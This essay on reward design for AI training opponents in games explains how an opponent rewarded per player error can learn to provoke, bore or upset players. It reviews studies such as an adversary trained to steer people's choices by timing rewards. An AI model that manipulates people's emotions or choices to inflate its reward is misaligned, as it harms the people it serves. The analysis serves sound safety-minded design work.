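# How to reward a training opponent for exposing skill gaps and not for upsetting the player

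## Why a reward for mistakes also pays for upsetting the player

A training opponent is an AI player rewarded for exposing the human player's weaknesses, not for winning. A chess coach does something similar with a pupil who overlooks knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once), steering games towards positions with forks even if the coach loses some of them. To get software to do this, a developer needs a number that rises when the software finds a weakness, and the obvious choice is the number of mistakes the player makes. But people also make mistakes when they are angry, rattled or demoralised, so an opponent rewarded for each mistake gets the same reward whether the player misunderstood the position or had just read an insult in the chat window.

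Herrmann (2026), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, describes a sparring partner as a friendly opponent who pushes trainees to their limits while avoiding harm to them. A reward that counts the player's mistakes encourages the opponent to push but doesn't penalize it for causing harm.

### Playing to win and playing to expose

Many game-playing AIs learn by reinforcement learning. The program plays a very large number of games and receives a number, the reward, after a move or at the end of a game. A training procedure adjusts the program to make the choices that led to high reward more likely. The goal is the highest expected total reward, which is the average over all the ways a game might go. Any other feature of the program's behaviour matters only if it changes that average. If the reward is 1 for each mistake by the other side, the program tends towards whatever produces mistakes.

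DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) is a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its developers found that having every agent play to win was not enough, so they added "exploiter agents" to expose the main agent's flaws rather than to beat every opponent. They compared these agents to the friends with whom a human player practises particular strategies. The finished system ranked above 99.8% of active players. The main agent was a neural network that could not get upset, so any flaw an exploiter found was a flaw in its play. A human learner can also make mistakes because they are upset, so an opponent rewarded for exposing mistakes can earn that reward by upsetting them.

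Reinforcement learning can also find strategies that a human teacher would avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses Cicero and Diplodocus, two programs that play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Both drew heavily on human knowledge in training but still arrived at strategies that human experts thought unusually risky. Cicero took actions that can lose another player's trust if it repeats them too often. Diplomacy is very different from coaching, but the case suggests that a training opponent that started from the games of considerate human coaches would still soon learn to provoke the player if provocation were rewarded.

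### How an engine scores an error

Somebody or something has to decide what counts as a mistake. In chess that job falls to an engine, a program such as Stockfish that plays far better than any human. Engines score positions in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains, the score rolls material, king safety, the activity of the pieces and other features into one number, and it is not itself a probability of winning. The cost of a move is then the drop in the score. *VAM* (2026), which used chess to study reinforcement learning, gives the usual formula, with both evaluations taken from the mover's side:

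centipawn loss = max(0, evaluation before the move − evaluation after it)

A perfect move costs nothing, and no move can earn credit.

The same raw centipawn loss means different things in different positions, which Ismail (2022) calls the measure's main weakness in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*. The chess site Lichess gives the example of a player who loses 300 centipawns, which is a disaster in an equal game but "largely irrelevant" in one already won or lost. *Ailed* (2026), which describes a chess engine with simulated moods, points out that centipawn loss also shrinks towards zero as the evaluation nears its floor, so play in hopeless positions looks better than it is.

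The common repair is to convert centipawns into an estimated chance of winning before taking the difference. Lichess fitted a curve to real games for this purpose:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

On this curve, losing 300 centipawns cuts a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 25% if she starts at 0, but only from about 97.5% to 93% if she starts at +1000.

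An error can now be defined as a move that a strong engine judges to be worse than the best available move by more than a stated margin. With a margin of ten percentage points, the first of those two moves is an error and the second isn't. Ten points is a common starting threshold. *LLM CHESS* (2025) follows Lichess in labeling moves as inaccuracies from 10 points, mistakes from 20 and blunders from 30. Moves in the lowest band aren't clearly errors, and *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tested chess commentary written by language models, left out the 60 of its 325 positions that fell between 10 and 20 points.

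Adding up errors also makes the reward depend on the length of the game. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) notes that a player can lower her average centipawn loss by dragging out a drawn game, since each harmless move brings the average down. An opponent that gets a point per error has a related incentive to prolong the game, because a longer game gives the player more chances to err.

These corrections all improve the measurement of how bad a move was, but they don't show why the player chose it. Lichess says that Stockfish can assess whether a move is sound but not how difficult it was to find. Stockfish also has no access to the player's state of mind, which affects how well they play. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) compared more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments with the choices of a much stronger engine,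 using a second engine of roughly human strength as a control. Players with less time on the clock departed from the control more often and played worse. Fatigue over the course of a game also hurt their play. Their knowledge of chess did not change during a game, so gaps in it can't explain these effects. The study found little influence from psychological factors, but it measured them by the time left on the opponent's clock, which is a poor guide to the effect of deliberate needling.

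Drawing errors out of people is also a legitimate part of playing well, which makes the mistake count harder to interpret. Ismail computed how many points each grandmaster gave up per game by departing from the engine's choices. Bobby Fischer gave up 0.75 and Magnus Carlsen 0.66, yet they were level on an overall score that also includes results. Ismail takes this to mean that Fischer's moves drew more errors from his opponents. Nobody can tell from the engine's numbers whether those moves set harder problems or unnerved people.

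### Tilt

Tilt is a poker term for a state in which anger or frustration makes someone play worse than they can. *Tilt in Online Poker* (Moreau, Chauchard and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an episode during which a player can no longer control their game by rational decisions. The causes it lists include frustration, tiredness, a sudden and statistically improbable loss, and a long run of small losses. Its data come from a questionnaire that 291 online players filled in about themselves, so they show how often players feel they tilt and what else goes with it, but not how much worse they play. The term has spread to video games, where *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) defines it similarly, as a state of frustration or upset that harms performance.

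Two of the causes on the poker list happen in the game itself, so an opponent could bring them about without typing a word. Provocation therefore has to include anything the opponent does, whether in words, timing or style of play, that raises the player's error rate by upsetting her. Experiments are needed to find out how far an opponent can do this, and the effect in the next example is an assumption.

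### Three opponents and one player

Suppose a chess player makes 40 moves a game. Some positions are hard for her because they depend on knight forks, which she doesn't understand. The rest are routine. When she is calm, she makes mistakes in 40% of hard positions and 5% of routine ones. Those rates rise to 50% and 25% when she is upset. These figures are invented.

She plays three opponents. Opponent A steers her into 10 hard positions a game and does not provoke her. Opponent B provokes her but rarely sets up forks, so she faces only 2 hard positions a game. Opponent C provokes her and also steers her into 10 hard positions a game.

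| Opponent | Provokes? | Hard positions | Routine positions | Expected errors per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 10 | 30 | 10 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.05 = 5.5 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 38 | 2 × 0.50 + 38 × 0.25 = 10.5 |
| C | Yes | 10 | 30 | 10 × 0.50 + 30 × 0.25 = 12.5 |

A plain count of errors ranks C first, B second and A last. This order makes no sense for teaching. Forks cause 4 of the player's 5.5 errors against A, so if she reviews the game, she will mostly see what she needs to learn. C shows her the same number of forks, but they are harder to pick out because 7.5 of her 12.5 errors fall in positions she normally handles well. B is close to useless, since only 1 of her 10.5 errors involves forks, yet it earns nearly twice A's reward.

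In a game with h hard positions, a calm player makes 2 + 0.35h errors and an upset one makes 10 + 0.25h. An opponent that upsets the player without creating any hard positions can expect 10 errors. An opponent that leaves her calm would need 25 hard positions out of 40 to overtake B, and 30 to match C. Steering a game into that many hard positions is difficult, while being unpleasant may take very little skill. Provocation also weakens the incentive to create hard positions, because each extra one adds 0.35 errors against a calm player and only 0.25 against an upset one.

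C's lead over A hardly depends on the invented figures. The two opponents offer the same positions, so C earns more whenever being upset raises the player's error rate in at least one kind of position and lowers it in neither. B's lead over A is more fragile. If the upset player's error rate in hard positions stays at 50%, B earns more than A only when her error rate in routine positions is above about 12%. Below that, B would earn the least of the three, and C would still earn the most. Weighting each error by how much it lowers the player's winning chances doesn't obviously solve the problem, since a piece left hanging in anger can lower them as much as a missed fork.

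### No intent to harm is needed

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates incentive, intent, covertness and harm, which the word "manipulation" tends to run together. It informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. A reward for errors therefore creates an incentive to provoke if upset players make more errors and the opponent has some way to upset them. Opponent B needs neither spite nor a concept of anger to learn this. If it occasionally tries something irritating during training, the extra errors raise its reward and reinforce the behaviour.

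The closest measured case is *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), which trained an AI to cause as many human mistakes as possible. On each of 350 trials, people saw either a "go" picture and had to press the space bar, or a "no-go" picture and had to hold back. Nine trials in ten were "go". The researchers first fitted a neural network to the responses of 770 people who saw the pictures in random order, then trained the adversary against that network. The adversary could change only the order of the pictures, not how many of each appeared, and it received no information about how a given person was responding. With 139 new people, it caused 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for random order.

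The adversary caused more errors by moving more of the no-go trials towards the end, when people were already more likely to slip, while keeping them spread out enough that nobody could save their attention for one short stretch. It had not been told that attention fades. The mistakes had little to do with misunderstanding the task, since the rule takes a few seconds to learn. A training opponent rewarded for errors can likewise exploit lapses instead of gaps in skill. The effect was modest (about 23% more errors), and the researchers did not measure emotion, so it is an inference that the same reward could lead an opponent to provoke anger.

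Another of their experiments shows how strongly the opponent's behavior depends on its reward. In a ten-round investment game, an adversary rewarded for its own earnings repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and paid back nothing in the last round. When the researchers used the same method to train a second adversary but rewarded it for equal earnings, the gap between the two players' earnings shrank.

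So a fix has to change either the reward or what the opponent can do. Candidates include measuring the player's errors against her own calm play, ignoring effects that pass through her emotions, comparing her with a reference player, rewarding what she learns, and restricting chat and timing. Most come from other settings and haven't been tested on this particular problem. Herrmann's search of the literature from 2015 to 2024 began with 650 papers that mention AI and sparring partners. Only 16 considered the relation between the two in any depth, and none of the literature he found explored games in depth. No published trainer appears to have combined these fixes and tried them on human players, so most claims about how well they would work rest on derivation or on results from related problems.

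## Which errors reveal a lack of skill

An engine's score doesn't show why a player overlooked a knight fork, so a designer has to ask whether she would probably have erred in the same position if she had been calm. If so, the error reveals a lack of skill. If she probably wouldn't have erred, and she was upset, the error is emotionally induced.

The question is about this player because an average player of her rating may have different gaps. The position stays the same so that difficulty doesn't change. The question covers any error, not only the identical bad move, since a player who doesn't understand forks can go wrong in several ways. The condition that she was upset is needed because calm people also make uncharacteristic errors.

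### Why one error rarely settles it

Nobody can run this test on a single move, because the player can't meet a position for the first time twice. A designer can only compare how often she errs in positions of that kind when she is calm and when she is upset. Take the invented player who faced the three opponents. In 100 fork positions she makes 50 errors while upset and would have made 40 while calm. If being upset never saves her from an error, 40 of those 50 would have happened anyway. On that assumption:

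share of an upset player's errors that she would have made anyway = calm error rate / upset error rate

This comes to 80% in fork positions and 20% in routine ones, where her error rate is 5% when calm and 25% when upset. Both figures are upper limits, because anger might sometimes make her concentrate harder, and then fewer of the errors she makes while upset are ones she would also have made while calm. The exact share can't be calculated from the error rates alone.

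A yes-or-no cutoff also works poorly. This player errs in only 40% of fork positions when calm, so she would "probably" have got any given one right, yet forks are her real weakness. It makes more sense to treat an error as stronger evidence of a gap the more often she would make it when calm. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, similarly called the validity of tests in general "a matter of degree, not all or none".

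Upsetting a player also makes each of her errors less informative, even though she makes more of them. Suppose a coach thinks there is a 10% chance that a new player has the fork gap. Without the gap, she would err as often in fork positions as in routine ones. If she is calm, an error is eight times as likely with the gap as without it (40% against 5%). One error therefore raises the coach's estimate from 10% to 47%, and an error in a second fork position raises it to 88%. If she is upset, an error is only twice as likely with the gap (50% against 25%). One error then raises the estimate to 18%, and the coach needs six errors in six fork positions to reach 88%.

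### Five sources of error

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason distinguished slips from mistakes. A person who slips intends the right thing but does something else, while a person who makes a mistake does what she intended, but the intention was wrong. Reason also set apart lapses, by which he chiefly meant failures of memory. Here the word also covers wandering attention. For a training opponent, it helps to separate five sources of error.

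| Source | Example in chess | Would she repeat it when calm? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | She does not recognise a knight fork | Often |
| Slip | She means to put her rook on one square and releases it on the next | Rarely |
| Lapse of attention | She forgets a bishop that she noticed a minute ago | Rarely, unless she is tired |
| Emotion | She attacks recklessly to punish an opponent who taunted her | Rarely |
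| Bad luck | Two moves look equally good to her and she picks the worse one | About half the time |

These sources of error overlap. Anger often harms play by causing a slip or a lapse, so the resulting move can look exactly like ordinary carelessness. Bad luck can be hard to distinguish from missing knowledge, because a stronger player might have seen which of the two moves was better. Luck can also hide a gap when a player finds the right move for the wrong reason.

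Construct-irrelevant variance is test theorists' term for score differences that come from something the test is not meant to measure. A maths exam in difficult English has this fault, because it partly measures reading. A count of chess errors has it too if it partly measures how well the opponent can upset people. The opposite fault, construct underrepresentation, is leaving out part of what the test should cover. An opponent that set up only forks would have this fault, because it would not test the player's endgame skill.

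It is hard to tell whether a player lacks knowledge or fails to use it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a neural network that predicts which move a human of a given rating would play. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at a low rating setting and picks the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, with almost no difference between rating settings. When the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, the share of best moves at the lowest setting rose from 14% to 83%. The network was imitating a weak player's blunders even though it had the information needed to avoid them. Human beginners may be different, but the result is a reason not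 to infer a particular gap in knowledge from a typical beginner's error.

### What predicts a blunder

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) found that a chess player's rating is a poor guide to when she will err, which suggests that errors don't mainly reflect general skill. They studied endings with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these completely, so a blunder could be defined exactly as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their amateur data held 24.6 million such positions from an online chess server. To test predictions, they took the most common positions and balanced the sample so that half the moves were blunders and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

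| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time the player has left | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Share of legal moves that are blunders | 73% |
| All features of the position | 75% |
| Position, ratings and time together | 75% |

Most of the predictive power came from one number, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple formula roughly describes its effect. Call this share b, and suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. Then:

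error rate = b / (c − (c − 1) × b)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for grandmasters. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for grandmasters. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%. A grandmaster in the more dangerous position therefore errs more often (about 8%) than an amateur in the safer one (about 6%).

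Skill still matters, but a rating is a single number for a whole player, while positions vary enormously. When the researchers held the exact position fixed, in 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy and the clock times with 54%. A designer who counts errors without controlling for the position will therefore mostly measure how dangerous the positions were.

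An error can be hard to interpret even when the position is fixed. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The study includes no explanation, but the stronger players may have applied a sound general rule where it fails. Chess players are also not especially good at spotting blunders. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and picked the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the researchers' model.

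*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia networks, later extended blunder prediction from simple endings to whole games. It defined a blunder as a move that costs at least ten percentage points of winning chances. On a balanced sample, a neural network given only the board predicted blunders with 67.7% accuracy. Adding the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's score for the position raised this to 71.7%. A larger network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the people who reached a common position blundered there. The two tasks aren't exactly comparable, because positions recur mainly in openings and endings, but the paper suggests that grouping people together reduces noise, making it easier to predict that many players will blunder in a position than that a particular player will. *Maia-2* (2024) points to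 the related difficulty that bad moves can be more random than good ones.

Much of this work leaves out the moves people make under the most time pressure. The blunder predictor's training data excluded moves made with under 30 seconds left. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes the newer Maia-3, uses a test set with a similar cutoff because positions in time trouble tend to be noisier. Other recent models include clock information. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) gave a network the previous 20 moves along with the board, which improved its prediction of the next move by 5.24 percentage points. Adding clock information improved it by another 2.38 points. He argues that a player who has just blundered thinks differently from one who is building an advantage. That may be true, but recent moves also reveal the player's plans, so the gain is not a measure of emotion.

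The closest published match to the counterfactual test concerns time pressure. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a network to imitate human moves given the board, the clocks and the recent pace of play. In positions where real players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the players blundered in 11.6% of cases and the network in 11.4%. When they kept the boards the same but gave the network the timing inputs of an unhurried player, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. By the formula for shared errors, up to 79% of the network's blunders in time trouble would also have happened with the unhurried inputs. They note that their results describe models fitted to human games, not human behaviour itself. Repeating the experiment with anger would be harder, because game records include the clock but not the player's mood.

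These models also describe typical players of a given rating, while the calm test concerns one person. *Matilda* (2026) reports that an early method of adapting Maia to an individual needed at least 5,000 of that player's games, and that a newer one can predict a player's moves from about 20. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) extends Maia-2's settings for groups of players to settings for individuals. A method that predicts someone's moves better overall may still predict their errors poorly, since errors are harder to predict.

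### Hard cases

A trap that tempts greed is fairly easy to classify. The opponent leaves a pawn unprotected, the player takes it, and she loses her queen. If she grabs pawns like this when she is calm, the error reveals a lack of skill and a coach would want to see it. It doesn't if she normally leaves bait alone and took this pawn because she was desperate to make up for a humiliating loss.

A bluff in poker often works by making a player afraid of losing more money. That fear is part of the game, so a fold isn't an emotionally induced error just because she felt some of it. A mistaken fold shows a lack of skill if she would also have folded to the same bet on an ordinary evening. If the opponent adds a taunt to the bet, the test is whether she would have folded to the same bet without the taunt. Folding the better hand can also be bad luck rather than an error, if it was the correct decision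 given the cards she could see.

Anxiety can cause an error indirectly by using up the player's time. An anxious player might check every move three times, then blunder with ten seconds left. She might make the same blunder if she were calm but equally short of time, so a test that holds the clock fixed would wrongly count it as revealing a lack of skill. A better test keeps the position but gives her the time she would have had if she had been calm from the start. Slow play does not prove anxiety, however. Anderson and colleagues found that players blundered more often on moves they spent longer on, even in the same position, which suggests that they were unsure what to do.

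"Calm" has to mean the player's ordinary, attentive state before the opponent disturbed it, not just freedom from anger and fear, because a relaxed player can still be bored or overconfident. An opponent that dawdles over every obvious move may bore her until her attention drifts. Another might lose several games on purpose, making her so confident that she stops checking for threats. The resulting errors don't reveal a lack of skill unless she is careless in most long games or whenever she is winning, in which case they reveal a habit she could work on.

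A skill gap that shows only under pressure is the hardest case. Some players find forks reliably in quiet practice but miss them whenever the game matters. The test classifies those errors as emotionally induced, because the players would not make them when calm. But these players don't grasp forks securely enough for a tournament, and a coach who watched them only in practice would never discover the gap.

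### Whether composure is part of the skill

This case raises the main objection to the definition. Competitive players have to perform under time pressure, with something at stake, against an opponent who wants them to fail. If staying calm is part of playing well, errors made while upset also reveal a lack of skill. A test based on calm play would then discard the errors that some players most need to work on.

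Evidence from sport and policing suggests that people can learn to perform better under pressure. Low, Sandercock and colleagues, in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, combined 14 studies with 394 participants. In each study, one group practised a skill under simulated pressure, such as evaluation by coaches, prize money or a forfeit for failure, and a control group practised without it. In a later test under pressure, the first group did better by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, or 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.94) without one outlying study. In a golf experiment with an effect close to the overall average, the group that had trained under pressure holed a little over 2.5 more putts out of 25.

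*Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training in music, describes a study of 17 police officers who at first shot worse at an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges than at cardboard targets. Some of them then had three one-hour practice sessions against an opponent who fired back, and afterwards they no longer shot worse under fire, while the officers who practised on cardboard targets still did.

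It is unclear how far these results apply to board games or video games. The studies trained physical skills such as putting and shooting, and only one checked whether the benefit lasted. Participants also faced the same kinds of pressure in the test as in practice. The results support the claim that composure can be trained, but they don't show that insults from a chess program would train it.

The studies also don't justify rewarding an opponent for the player's errors. They measured how well people performed under pressure after training, but this reward depends on how badly the player performs now. The opponent gains no reward by easing off when she is struggling. Upsetting someone also isn't the same as training her. Low and colleagues cite an experiment in which dart players who practised throwing under pressure kept up their performance in a later pressured test, while players who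 were exposed to pressure without practising got worse.

In *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, a position statement for Australian practitioners, Schweickle, Appaneal and colleagues (2026) advise coaches to teach ways of coping first, explain the purpose of pressure training, raise the pressure gradually and debrief athletes afterwards. They warn that too much pressure without support can strain the relationship between coach and athlete, and they advise against pressure training while athletes are learning new skills. Low and colleagues are more favourable to pressure training for novices, because both novices and experienced performers benefited in their studies. But the studies of novices used only one session of pressure training, so they are a poor guide to months of practice with a training opponent.

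The best reply to the objection is that the designer must state, before training starts, the conditions in which the player should be able to use the skill. One designer may want the player to find forks in an untimed game at home, while another may want her to find them with a minute left in front of spectators. The second designer should compare the player's errors with how she would play with that clock and those spectators if the opponent did nothing to upset her. An error caused by nerves in front of the crowd is construct-irrelevant for the first designer, but the second designer's test would be incomplete without it.

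The conditions have to be specific, such as "one minute left and fifty spectators", because a vague condition like "performs well under pressure" could let an insult pass as a fair test. A poker player who expects opponents to needle her might reasonably want to practise against needling. The designer can offer this as a separate exercise, with her agreement, and measure whether she copes better over time. The designer should keep her errors in that exercise out of the record of what she understands about poker.

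## How far an opponent can cause errors through emotion

A reward for errors encourages provocation only if upsetting people makes them play worse. Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) tested this at Carnegie Mellon University in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*. Forty people played a strategy game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that either encouraged or disparaged them.

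### Insults from a robot

The game had 35 rounds. In each one, the player saw eight gates and chose one to attack. She won a reward if nobody was guarding the gate and paid a penalty if somebody was. The screen showed her the reward, the penalty and the chance of a guard for every gate, so she could in principle work out which was best:

expected value = reward × (1 − chance of a guard) − penalty × chance of a guard

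A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25% chance of a guard is worth 8 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 5 points on average.

Twenty people heard remarks such as "I have to say you are a great player", while the other twenty heard that they were terrible. The remarks were scripted and did not depend on how well anyone played. The robot used the same strategy in both groups. Players saw their results only after the last round, so they couldn't check whether the criticism was fair.

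To measure how rationally people played, Roth and colleagues used quantal response, a game theory model in which people choose better options more often but not always. The chance of choosing a gate is proportional to exp(λ × expected value). At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and she picks the best gate more reliably as λ rises. The best-fitting λ was 0.58 for the encouraged group and 0.51 for the disparaged group. Under this model, if there were only two gates and one was worth 3 points more than the other, the encouraged group would pick the worse gate about 15% of the time and the disparaged group about 18%, which is roughly a fifth more errors.

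Roth and colleagues conclude that the discouraging robot made people play less rationally, but their evidence is weak. They fitted one value of λ to all the rounds in each group and give no significance test or margin of error for the difference. With 20 people in a group, a few careless players could account for it. The disparaged group also beat the robot slightly more often (16 of 20 players, against 15 of 20), but not significantly so.

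Some of the participants came back for a second session in which the robot switched to the opposite kind of remark. Their results don't fit the conclusion well:

| Order of remarks | λ in first session | λ in second session |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, then disparaging | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Disparaging, then encouraging | 0.39 | 0.49 |

In the first session, the people in this subgroup who heard insults played more rationally than those who heard praise. Both groups then improved, whether the robot switched from insults to praise or from praise to insults. Practice is the obvious explanation, and its effect looks at least as large as that of the remarks.

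The experiment also had no silent robot for comparison, so it's unclear whether praise helped, insults hurt, or any talking was a distraction. Twelve participants thought the robot was trying to distract them, and four of those had heard only encouragement. In an earlier study, people who played the same game online against a computer had a λ of 0.77, well above both of Pepper's groups. But those players earned more if they played better, while Pepper's opponents got a fixed payment, so the difference can't be attributed to the talking alone.

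The evidence that the robot affected people's mood is stronger. Participants who heard insults felt less happy afterwards (p = 0.037) and liked the activity less (p = 0.008). They did not report feeling more worked up or less in control, so the robot seems to have lowered their mood rather than made them angry.

Hostility can also improve performance. Roth and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Spatola and colleagues (2018), in which having a threatening robot present improved people's control of their attention. A threat might make people concentrate harder, which would help more with a narrow task than with weighing up eight gates. Trash talk from a human rival might likewise spur some players to try harder. Insults may not always cause errors, then, but this offers limited reassurance about a training opponent, because Pepper followed a fixed script, while an opponent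 that learns from its reward would drop the remarks that sharpen a player's concentration and repeat the ones that spoil it.

### How strong provocation would have to be

The Pepper result suggests a rough size for the effect, though it is uncertain and comes from a different game. If provocation raised error rates by a fifth, the invented chess player who errs in 40% of fork positions and 5% of routine ones when calm would err in 48% and 6%.

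She would make an expected 5.5 errors a game against opponent A, which gives her 10 fork positions and leaves her calm. She would make 6.6 against opponent C, which gives her the same positions and also provokes her, and about 3.2 against opponent B, which provokes her but sets up only 2. She would make more errors against B than against A only if provocation roughly doubled her error rates, and the Pepper experiment found nothing close to that.

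If the effect is this small, a reward for errors would still favour opponents that find the player's weakness. It would also favour adding insults, as long as they had no downside for the opponent. A developer who checked only whether the opponent was setting up forks would see that it was, and could miss the insults.

### What players say about tilt

Insults from a stranger's robot in a laboratory are a mild provocation, and competitive players describe stronger reactions. Cregan, Toth and Campbell (2024), in *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?*, surveyed 1,007 video-game players about tilt. Participants rated how often and how intensely they tilted on five-point scales, and the two ratings were added to give a tilt score. They also answered questions about their emotions, coping strategies and gaming habits.

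Anger was by far the strongest of the eleven predictors, with a standardised coefficient of 0.559. The model predicts that a player who is one standard deviation angrier than another, but alike on the other ten measures, will have a tilt score 0.559 standard deviations higher. Together the eleven predictors explained a third of the variation in tilt scores. Anxiety (0.001) and dejection (−0.018) added almost nothing once the model included anger. If these relationships were causal, an opponent would gain more by making a player angry than by making her anxious or dejected.

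They may not reflect causes, however. Participants rated their emotions in relation to tilt, and being angry or frustrated is part of what gamers mean by the word, so some of the link between anger and tilt is built into the questions. Cregan and colleagues also caution that nobody has yet validated a measure of tilt in gaming, and theirs had only two items. The survey did not record how anyone played, so it can't show how many errors a tilted player makes.

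The smaller coefficients also matter to a designer. Players who coped by seeking distraction, such as taking a break to do something else they enjoyed, reported less tilt (−0.114). So did players with more years of experience (−0.091), while those who played more hours a week reported slightly more (0.063). A training opponent will often face learners, who have had less time to get used to losing. If breaks do calm players, an opponent rewarded for the player's errors also has an incentive to keep an angry player at the board.

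Participants who played mainly to win had higher tilt scores than those who played for fun or to improve, although the reason for playing explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Players of online battle arena games, in which teams of strangers fight each other, reported more anger than players of action-adventure games. Cregan and colleagues suggest that abuse between players may explain this. They cite a study in which toxic behaviour, mostly insults and complaints about teammates, disrupted 70% of 328 such matches.

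The poker survey by Moreau and colleagues suggests that tilt can matter outside the game. Players who reported tilting more often also had more symptoms of problem gambling. In the best-fitting model, tilt had a coefficient of 0.49 and irrational beliefs about gambling 0.20, and together they explained 45% of the variation in problem gambling. About one in ten players was a probable problem gambler.

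It is unclear whether tilt causes gambling problems, since people with a gambling problem may tilt more because they can't afford to lose. But if a training opponent plays for real money, upsetting the player may do more harm by contributing to a gambling problem than by causing a few extra errors.

### Does losing one game spoil the next?

If losing upsets players and upset players make more errors, people should do worse in the game after a loss. Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, looked for this pattern on Lichess. They sampled 40 players from each of three rating bands and added 25 grandmaster accounts. The lowest band and the grandmasters alone played more than 800,000 games in which each side had one minute for all its moves. People often play such games back to back, which should make any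 effect of a loss on the next game easier to see.

Their model estimated a player's chance of winning each game from four things:

log-odds of winning = player's usual strength + b × (recent win rate − usual win rate) + effect of colour + effect of rating difference

A positive b means that a player does worse after losing and better after winning. The model estimated b for each player and an average for each group, which was close to zero in every group. The average was also close to zero when the researchers counted the last ten games instead of only the last one, and when they looked at grandmasters' three-minute games. The method could detect small effects, since it showed that playing White raised a 50% chance of winning to 52% in the lowest band and 56% among grandmasters.

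A few grandmasters may play differently after a loss, but the apparent effects among players in the lowest band could be due to chance. Across these two groups, the estimated effect of having won the last game instead of losing it ranged from a 10-point fall in the chance of winning to a 12-point rise, though most individual estimates were compatible with no effect or almost none. To check how much chance could explain, Gee and colleagues shuffled the order of results for some of the players 1,000 times. The shuffled games produced individual effects about as large as the real ones for players in the lowest band, but the match was poorer for grandmasters.

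This is good evidence that an ordinary loss does little lasting harm to most players, but it is a much weaker test of deliberate provocation. Lichess assigned opponents more or less at random from players of similar strength, and few of them can have planned to upset the other player. Losing is also routine for people who have played thousands of games. Suppose one loss in ten infuriates a player and cuts her chance of winning the next game by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all her losses, the drop is only 1 point, but a provoking opponent would try to make every loss infuriating.

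The model can also miss an effect because it compares games after a loss with games after a win. A loss might make a player reckless while a win makes her overconfident. If both hurt her play equally, b would be zero. Gee and colleagues say that separating the two effects is an important next step. A furious player can also log off for the evening and may have calmed down by her next game.

Game results are also a coarse measure, because a player may make several extra errors and still win if her opponent makes more. The study looked at how one game affects the next, so it could not detect an opponent who upset someone on move 10 and profited on move 15. To detect this, researchers would need to compare move quality before and after a provocation within the same game.

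Experiments in which researchers decide who loses come closer to what an opponent could do, because an opponent much stronger than the player can also choose when the player loses. Gee and colleagues cite one such experiment using competitive video games, in which people randomly assigned to win did better in later contests than those assigned to lose. The result doesn't show that emotion was responsible, because losing might also reduce a player's confidence or persuade her to change a sound strategy.

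### Training an adversary on a model of human choice

None of this work involved an opponent that learned how to cause errors. Dezfouli and colleagues built several such opponents, including the one that rearranged go and no-go pictures. Another of their experiments shows more clearly how an opponent can learn to influence people.

On each trial, a person chose between a square on the left and one on the right, then saw either a smiley face worth one cent or a sad face worth nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay out. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could control only when the rewards were available. The researchers trained and used it in three steps.

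1. They fitted a model of human choice. They took the choices of 484 people who had played without this adversary and trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of what has happened, to predict each person's next choice. Training minimised the sum of −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the choice the person actually made.
2. They trained the adversary against the model. With the network fixed, they used reinforcement learning to train a second program, which received a reward each time the network chose the target. This program could read the network's memory, so it knew what the simulated person was likely to do next.
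3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people. The network no longer made choices but followed each person's choices and updated its memory. The adversary used that memory to decide which squares would pay out next.

People chose the target on 70% of trials. The comparison figure of 50% is what one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. It was not measured in a control group, so the exact size of the effect is a little uncertain. The adversary reached 76% against the network itself.

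In simulated games, the adversary began by rewarding the target square repeatedly until the player settled on it. It then used up the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that square and would never see them. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some players tended to try the other square once and go straight back if they got nothing. For these players, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

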